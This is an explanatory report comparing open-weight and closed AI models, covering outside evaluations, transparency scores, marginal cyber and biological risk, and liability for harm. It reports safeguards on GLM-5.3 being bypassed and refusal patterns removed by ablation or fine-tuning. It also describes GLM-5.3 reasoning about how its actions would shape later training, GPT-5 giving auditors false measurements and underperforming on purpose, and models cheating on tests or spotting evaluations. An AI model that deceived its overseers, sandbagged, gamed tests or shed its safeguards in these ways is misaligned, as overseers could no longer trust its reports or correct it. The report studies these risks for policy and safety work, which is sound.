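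CAISI is not neutral. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates". Sceptics can repeat its tests on the public weights, but only where the questions are public too. CAISI keeps some of its tests private, which stops developers from training on the questions but also makes its results harder to check.

Agreement between evaluators with different interests is therefore valuable, as in the case of GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. But the security company Irregular, which tested the official weights on 13 simulated cyberattacks, also found that the model refused nothing. It completed three of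 the attacks at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from memory, which could help it spot the change. A high score on such tests could therefore reflect familiarity with the program as well as skill at finding flaws.

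### Llama 4 and the value of a fixed version

A downloaded copy doesn't change, so two teams can test the same version a year apart. They can also check whether it matches the model the company advertised.

In April 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second. Meta's announcement said it belonged to an "experimental chat version", but many readers missed this. People who tried the downloadable model noticed that it wrote differently from the LMArena version, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis.

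LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it. If the model had been closed, outsiders would have had no independent copy to compare with the customised one. The episode is evidence about how Meta presented its results, but it concerned the model's popularity, not its safety.

Developers can also change a test. Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that it removed some automatic checks against cheating because they rejected valid answers, and had an AI model inspect the solutions instead. That may be reasonable, and anyone who doubts it can test the model with the original checks.

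### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer that keeps its weights private can hide this text or show only a summary, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In some cases, it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. The researchers came across this reasoning while reviewing records of standard tests that did not mention training, and they had not tried to provoke it.

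They call it "update-aware reasoning". It matters because a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training leaves its goals unchanged, and then pursue them afterwards. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it took to be the developer's, rather than harmful goals of its own.

Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit developed during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Researchers cannot confirm this from the final weights. They would need to examine the model at several points during its training, which only Z.ai can arrange.

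### Looking inside and retraining

With the weights, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce an answer. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the numbers inside each of 13 open chat models as it processed harmful and harmless requests. The average difference formed a single consistent pattern. Removing that pattern from the calculations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

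In the government's tests, CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals intact and noted that users can remove them with methods of this kind. The safeguard results therefore show the minimum help a determined attacker could get from the model.

Fine-tuning experiments show how training changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open models on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o through the company's paid fine-tuning service, but they could not see what had changed inside the model. With open weights, Turner and colleagues could change a tiny part of the model and trace the result.

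### Why nobody can read weights like source code

A bank's software might contain a line that blocks withdrawals above £500. A programmer can find that line, understand it and change the limit. A file of weights has no such line. Reading Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights at one per second would take almost 26,000 years, and the reader would learn little, because the numbers have no labels and each one affects the output only in combination with many others.

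The individual values inside a model are hard to interpret because each can reflect several concepts at once. Suppose, to simplify, that text about medicine raises two values by 3 and 1, and text about cooking raises them by 1 and 3. If both values have risen by 4, the text is about both subjects, but someone who looks only at the first value cannot tell how much each subject contributed. A real model has thousands of such values at each step and represents far more concepts than it has values, so the concepts overlap in complicated ways.

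Researchers can isolate some of these patterns, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusals. But they cannot yet list everything a model has learned, so the argument that open-source software is safer because many people inspect it applies only partly to weights.

They rely mostly on tests, which can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 conversations, the chance of missing it in n random tests is

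(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a model behaves harmfully in one of every 10,000 conversations, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will show no harmful behaviour. Yet in ten million conversations, the model would behave harmfully about 1,000 times. If the behaviour appears only after a particular phrase, testers who don't know the phrase may never see it, however many ordinary questions they ask.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how they might be tested or scored that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, whether a model is open or closed.

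### What the weights leave out

Weights contain traces of the training data but no list of it. When GLM-5.3 reproduces a program from memory, outsiders can infer that the program was probably in the data, but a text that the model fails to repeat may also have been there. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed.

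Outsiders also can't use released weights to learn about versions that the company discarded. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before it launched Llama 4, but they learned this from leaderboard data, not from the models Meta published. If a company tries many versions and reports the best score, part of that score may be luck.

The weights also do not include the company's internal test results. CAISI could measure GLM-5.2's skill at cyberattacks, but its measurements do not show whether Z.ai had made similar ones before the release. The released file would be the same whether a company had found a danger and published anyway or had never tested for one.

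Outsiders also can't tell from the weights how the company uses the model internally, such as whether it lets the model write code for the next version or who supervises that work. The company's public service may also differ from the downloaded model. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's own service could give different results, especially for safeguards.

Outsiders can't tell from the weights why a company released them. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 for about two weeks before the weights were due, and cited cybersecurity risks for the delay. The delay also kept hosting companies from competing with Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that any work on safeguards during those weeks achieved little, but they don't show which motive mattered more.

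### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much of this missing information companies publish. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how the company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. Companies earn points for disclosure, so a company can earn one by describing a risk clearly, whether or not it has dealt with the risk.

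The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, covered ten companies. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the highest scores ranged only from 47 to 54. The average was 37. The average rose to 58 in 2024, when companies began submitting their own reports to the researchers and some disclosed new information in the process. It fell to 41 in December 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

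Part of that fall comes from stricter indicators and a different set of companies, but companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the researchers themselves had to compile the reports for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

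The December 2025 scores are the newest. Each company's score is based on one main model.

| Company | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 |
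| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

The five developers of open models averaged 50 and the eight developers of closed ones about 35. IBM accounts for much of the difference. The other open developers averaged about 39, only four points more than the closed ones. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below OpenAI, although anyone could download their models.

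Whether a company sells mainly to businesses may affect its score in the index more than whether it publishes weights. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which have the three highest scores, all do. A bank may ask about a model's training data before signing a contract, which users of free chat apps rarely do. The four companies in the index that sell to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models.

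*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on each company's own priorities. Meta, for example, had the highest score in 2023 but lost 29 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while still publishing the weights of its main models.

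### What evaluators can see inside a closed company

Some closed developers have let selected outsiders see more than customers can. In 2025, Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its launch. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements and sometimes underperformed on purpose so that nobody would remove its abilities. GPT-5 deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3.

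CAISI also had special access in 2026, when it compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked the public versions' filters. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in building an attack on browser software, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI later scored Kimi K3 at 32%. An ordinary customer could not have measured the closed models' full ability, because the filters would have blocked some of the work.

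Outsiders gained more access that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can remove a limited amount of confidential material from their reports but cannot veto publication. In November, OpenAI agreed to work with four groups of embedded assessors, including Apollo and METR. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI sets the scope with them, can remove confidential information and may ask for a delay.

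Embedded evaluators may be able to find out how a behaviour develops, which Højmark and Newman could not settle for GLM-5.3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. To apply such a method to a company's model, researchers need to follow the model through training.

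| Question | Public weights | Deep access at a closed company |
|---|---|---|
| How does this version behave? | Yes, and anyone can repeat the test | Yes, but only selected evaluators can |
| Can retraining remove its refusals? | Yes | Only if the company allows retraining |
| When did a behaviour appear in training? | Usually not, since most companies publish only the final version | Yes, with access to training records |
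| What did the company's own tests find? | No | Yes, if the agreement covers them |
| How does the company use and monitor the model? | No | Yes, if the agreement covers it |
| Why did the company release or withhold it? | No | Partly, from documents and interviews |

Deep access has its own weaknesses. The company chooses the evaluators, who may hesitate to criticise it if they want to be invited back. Readers have to trust the evaluators' conclusions because nobody else can repeat the work. Evaluators who find a problem also can't necessarily make the company fix it.

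Public weights and deep access can also complement each other. For example, outsiders can run the retraining test that was missing from Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open. But only someone with access to Meta's staff or records could find out whether Meta ran that test before publishing the weights, and what the result was.

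## Are models with public weights safer or more dangerous?

Someone who wants to misuse a model can do more harm with it if its weights are public, because they can remove its safeguards. The added danger depends on what the model can do and what attackers already have. The open models of 2025 probably added little risk of catastrophe. In 2026, open models began to build working attacks on up-to-date software, so the added danger from hacking is harder to dismiss. Wide access also helps people who defend software, but it does much less to protect against biological weapons.

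### Capability, safeguards and marginal risk

A model's capability is what it can do at its best, such as find a flaw in a web browser. The strength of its safeguards is how hard it is for someone to get dangerous help from it. Both affect the marginal risk of a release, as do the tools that attackers already have.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people a year try a certain kind of cyberattack, and 2% of them, or 20, succeed with existing tools. A new open model without safeguards would raise the success rate to 3%, or 30 attacks, so its marginal risk is 10 attacks a year. If the model's refusals kept nine in ten attackers from benefiting, the release would add only one attack. But once somebody shared a copy without the refusals, the increase would return to 10. If another developer had already published an equally capable model, the success rate would be 3% anyway, and the release would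 add almost no attacks.

A developer that looks only at marginal risk can miss a gradual increase in danger. Suppose eight developers, one after another, publish models that each raise the success rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Each release adds only two or three attacks a year, but together they double the annual total from 20 to 40. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn of this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study from OpenAI, and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, the total danger from what the model can do.

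A release could also lower risk if people switched to it from a more dangerous model. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States abandoned open models, potentially more dangerous Chinese ones would spread instead. He wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safe, capable open models from American developers. Ordinary users would benefit from a safer alternative, but someone planning an attack would still choose whichever model helped most.

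### How a model can pass its tests and become unsafe later

A model's refusal rate describes only the version that its developer tested, and altered copies may behave very differently.

Testing only the released version of a model can badly underestimate what people could do with its weights. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 0% as released because it always refused. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

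*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make this difficult. It reports that people have already altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That harm does not require a frontier model, so tests for catastrophic abilities would miss it.

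Altered copies can also endanger people who mean no harm. An open model may pass through several companies before it reaches a user, and any of them could add a hidden harmful behaviour that the original developer's tests would not reveal.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what altered copies of the model could do. The company had expected to release it in June 2025 but postponed the release twice. On 11 July, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not pull the weights back after release. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

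Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. To simulate such an attack, they used OpenAI's own training methods on copies of the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests, another to be as capable as possible in biology, and a third to solve hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not publish any of these copies.

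For comparison, the researchers used three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed o3. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

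| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level or slightly better on most tests, clearly better on one |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
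| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The extra training in hacking achieved little. The model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

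OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered copies did not reach "High" capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI therefore had evidence that the risk from releasing the weights was low, both in absolute terms and compared with the risk from models already available.

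The comparison may overstate the marginal risk, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model, and the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models might also have improved with it. But the tests may understate what gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data covered some skills poorly and that better software around the model could raise its scores. Most of the biology tests also used harmless questions in place of dangerous work, so they are indirect evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

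OpenAI received feedback from outside groups, including METR and SecureBio, but made the release decision itself. OpenAI's method is still more informative than a refusal rate. Meta mentioned no similar test when it announced Muse Spark Open.

The reassuring result on hacking did not hold for later models. In 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Fourteen months later, GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attacks in Irregular's tests. The two sets of tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but they show why a developer has to test each new model.

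### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents before training, so that the model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals.

In the 2025 *Deep Ignorance* experiments, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed material related to biological threats from some models' training data, then tried to teach those models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier safeguards that developers add after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

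However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The filter also removed many harmless documents, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The models were small by 2026 standards, so a frontier model might relearn the missing knowledge more easily or work it out from harmless sources.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction.

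Casper and colleagues criticise the evidence on filtering training data. Developers often do not disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering, so outsiders cannot tell why one filter works and another fails. Some of these critics also worked on *Deep Ignorance* and may be inclined to favour filtering. But their view that these details matter is plausible, since a model can still learn a lot from half a dataset.

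Hacking is harder to filter from training data than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both rely on ordinary programming. Moonshot nevertheless removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

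Suppose filtering lowers an attacker's chance of success on a task from 50% to 40% per attempt. That reduction may not matter much if the attacker can try again. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 97% to 92%.

The scores also don't show whether someone could restore the lost ability by retraining the model on the missing material, which *Deep Ignorance* tested in biology. They don't measure how the model would perform against a company that notices an attack and responds. More generally, benchmark scores can be a poor guide to practical use. Lambert (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* that the model received a mixed reaction despite its "incredible benchmarks".

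Some researchers are working on training methods that would make safeguards harder to remove. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions a recent study that found no current method could withstand every kind of tampering.

### How far behind are open models at hacking?

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. In the other, they had to carry out long attacks on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

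| Estimate | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Barry used a different index from AISI, so the higher figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't necessarily mean the gap widened.

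AISI considers its estimate from the long attacks less reliable because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so success in them does not guarantee success against a well-defended company. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adapt its set-up to get the best from each one.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find a new kind of flaw in April and an open one can do so in September, organisations have about five months to fix their systems. AISI warns that the next gap may be different, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large improvements in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind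 the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the offensive work.

An open model may be the best option for attackers even when it is months behind closed models. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of revealing their techniques and targets to a closed model's developer held many attackers back. GLM-5.2 removed that risk and was also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though that model was less capable.

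### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

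Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models and would benefit if customers or lawmakers came to see a cheaper open competitor as dangerous. Comparing safeguards also favours closed models, since their developers can run filters that users cannot switch off.

Z.ai's own marketing supports the finding on capability. The company advertised a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower. Z.ai wanted to impress customers and Anthropic wanted to warn about a competitor, but both described a model with strong hacking skills. Irregular also saw the model repeatedly ignore instructions in tests separate from the simulated attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks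 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks (quoted in Baptista and Chen). Of these protections, only the effects of the training carry over to downloaded weights. Z.ai also gave selected security partners access first, but its two-week delay left defenders little time.

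It is harder to tell how much harm GLM-5.3 has caused. More than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote that there was little public evidence of a change and that even an open release of Claude Mythos would have been "more or less fine". A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous, and conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

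The rise in reported flaws doesn't show whether models with public weights are safer or more dangerous. Defenders report flaws too, so the rise may partly reflect defensive work, and closed models can find the same flaws. A count of successful attacks in which investigators could identify the model would be better evidence, though it would probably miss many attacks by people who ran a model privately.

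### Does wide access help people defend software?

Anthropic and the signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software need advanced tools too. These groups maintain much of the software that others rely on, but a closed developer may not include them in an early-access programme. An open model can also help when a closed one refuses legitimate work, as happened when Hugging Face investigated a break-in that July.

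Defenders can do a great deal with a capable model. The organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But the model was closed, so their success supports giving defenders access more than it supports publishing weights.

After someone finds a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, and users have to install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the time between those two steps for Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes changes to the program's code before it sends the new version to users, so anyone can study a security fix while most users still have the flaw.

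The researchers gave GLM-5.3 basic tools and public information and asked it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It identified the flaws and built a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that this worked against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000. Firefox 159 then closed the hole. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have had to get people to visit the page, so the model did only part of what a successful crime requires.

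A simple calculation shows why faster tools can hurt defenders even if both sides use them. Count from the day both sides learn of a flaw. Users are exposed for

f + r − a

days, where f is the time defenders need to write a fix, r is the time users then take to install it, and a is the time attackers need to build an attack. A result of zero or less means that users are protected in time.

Suppose the fix takes 10 days to write (f) and 15 to install (r), and the attack comes after 30 days (a). Then f + r − a = 10 + 15 − 30 = −5, so the fix is in place five days before the attack. If an AI model reduces both f and a to one day but installation still takes 15 days, users are exposed for 1 + 15 − 1 = 15 days.

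*Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) explains why installation is slow. Unlike attackers, organisations may need approval from several people before they change a system. Some also still run old machines because other programs depend on them.

Over several years, defenders may gain more than attackers. Once everyone has installed a fix, attackers can't use that flaw again. Developers can also use AI to check new code before they release it, which would leave fewer flaws to find. This depends on defenders finding flaws faster than they add new ones. Until then, organisations that update slowly face the greatest danger, and they would benefit if defenders had the strongest models some months before attackers.

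### Is the argument different for biology?

Wide access is less useful for defence against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine has to be developed, trialled, manufactured and distributed, and AI cannot make all of these steps fast. Deaths from an epidemic are also permanent, whereas a company can often restore its files after a cyberattack.

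The defenders are also easier to identify. Millions of people maintain software, while most work on vaccines and outbreaks takes place in universities, companies and public health agencies. A developer could vet these organisations and give them access to a closed model. Public weights would still help some defenders, such as hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers, but fewer defenders depend on open release than in software.

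Attackers still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, but a lack of expert advice may no longer be much of a barrier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These results measure the quality of the advice, not whether a novice could follow it successfully, so the size of the danger remains uncertain.

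Filtering is also more promising here than for hacking. A developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens without making it worse at programming or office work. It could then publish a model that still helps people defend software. Biologists would lose some legitimate uses, but closed models could provide many of those.

### Are open models like open-source software?

Supporters of open models often compare them with open-source software such as Linux, which many people examine and repair. The comparison holds for finding faults, as the outside tests of GLM-5.3 show.

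Openness works less well for repairing models, because nobody can correct weights line by line as programmers correct Linux code. A developer can retrain a model that has learned how to attack computer systems, but Casper and colleagues note that removing knowledge after training is difficult.

Even when a model is successfully fixed, only people who want the fixed version will use it. Firefox users have good reason to install an update that fixes a security flaw, because the flaw puts their own files at risk. Businesses have a similar reason to replace a model that gives their customers bad advice. But someone who uses a model for cyberattacks wants to keep its dangerous abilities and will ignore a safer version.

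The developer of a closed model can change which version everyone uses. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have replaced everyone's copy of the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If an open model proves dangerous, the remaining option is to protect what it might attack, as Mozilla did when it fixed Firefox.

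## Who answers for harm after an open release?

When a model with public weights causes harm, the people who altered or ran it are usually easier to hold responsible than the original developer, if they can be found. The law is unsettled on what the developer owes someone injured by a modified copy. The checks that large companies promised in 2026 mostly govern their own conduct before a release and give injured people no new rights.

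### What accountability requires

To hold a company accountable for harm, people must be able to find out what happened, identify who is responsible, require an explanation, and impose a remedy such as compensation or a fine. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, similarly defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct, another can question and judge it, and the first may face consequences.

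Transparency, or making information available, helps mainly with finding out what happened and who was responsible. A company that publishes its weights, data and test results is still not accountable if no court or regulator can make it pay for an injury. A hospital can keep its records private and still be accountable, because a court can order it to hand them over and compensate a patient.

If any one of the four abilities is missing, there is no remedy. If each has a 60% chance of being present when the earlier ones are, the chance of a remedy is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A company responsible for an injury that warrants $500,000 in compensation can then expect to pay about $65,000. So a company that cares only about profit would not spend $100,000 on a test that would have prevented the injury.

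### Following one harm along the chain

Suppose a large developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. A health-software company fine-tunes it to answer medical questions and publishes the altered weights. A hosting company runs this version, and an online pharmacy pays to use it in an app. On the app's advice, a patient takes ten times the correct dose of a heart medicine and ends up in hospital.

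| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own training records and tests | Its own service and its future releases |
| Health-software company | The examples it used for fine-tuning and its tests of the altered model | New downloads from its own page |
| Host | The pharmacy's account and any questions and answers it has stored | The pharmacy's access to its computers |
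| Pharmacy | Its patients' conversations, if the app stores them | The chatbot in its own app |

The patient knows only the pharmacy. A lawyer could work back from there, since the pharmacy knows its host, the host knows which file it runs, and the file's model card may list the original model. The lawyer can't trace the model further if someone kept no records or left out its origin. Casper and colleagues note that these long chains, which often cross borders, make it harder to tell who is accountable.

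Public weights also help the investigation. An expert can ask the original and altered models the patient's question 1,000 times each. If the original gives the dangerous dose twice and the altered version gives it 80 times, the fine-tuning probably introduced most of the fault. The health company's expert can repeat the test on the same files. But the test can't show whether the health company checked its model before publishing it, so the lawyer would still need the company's records.

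If the same harm involves a closed model, the health company fine-tunes it through the developer's service, and the developer hosts the altered model. The developer can see the fine-tuning examples, the accounts and any stored conversations, and can switch off the altered model for every customer on the day it learns of the injury. The lawyer has fewer companies to question, and one of them is probably large enough to pay.

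However, the closed developer also controls much of the evidence against it. If it has replaced the model since the injury, an outside expert can repeat the test only if the developer kept the old version and grants access. There may be no record of the conversations either. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg promised a private mode in which even the company could not see what people tell their AI agents. This would protect privacy but remove much of the advantage a closed service has in investigating harm.

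Accountability is weakest when someone runs an open model at home to harm others deliberately. No host or pharmacy has records in that case, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

### Is the developer liable for a modified copy?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so a fraud victim would need to use other laws.

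Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. In the pharmacy example, the health-software company would probably be liable for a fault that its fine-tuning introduced. The original developer could be liable if the fault was already in the weights it released.

Several points are unsettled:

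- **Control:** the directive counts a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it or consents to it. Open licences give everyone permission to modify the model. A court would have to decide whether such general permission is enough.
- **Free software:** the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's model may qualify. It is less likely that a model from a company that uses free releases to sell other products would.
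- **Earlier releases:** Meta published Muse Spark Open and Amazon published Ergo before the new rules began, so the older ones probably apply to both. Under those rules, lawyers disagree about whether software is a product at all. A company that substantially modifies either model and releases its version in 2027 could face the stricter new rules.

In the United States, state law mostly governs these questions. New York's highest court has decided two cases about safety guards on machines, which resemble a model's trained refusals. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that had been safe before the employer changed it. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) concerned a meat grinder without its guard. The court held that a manufacturer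 may still have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard.

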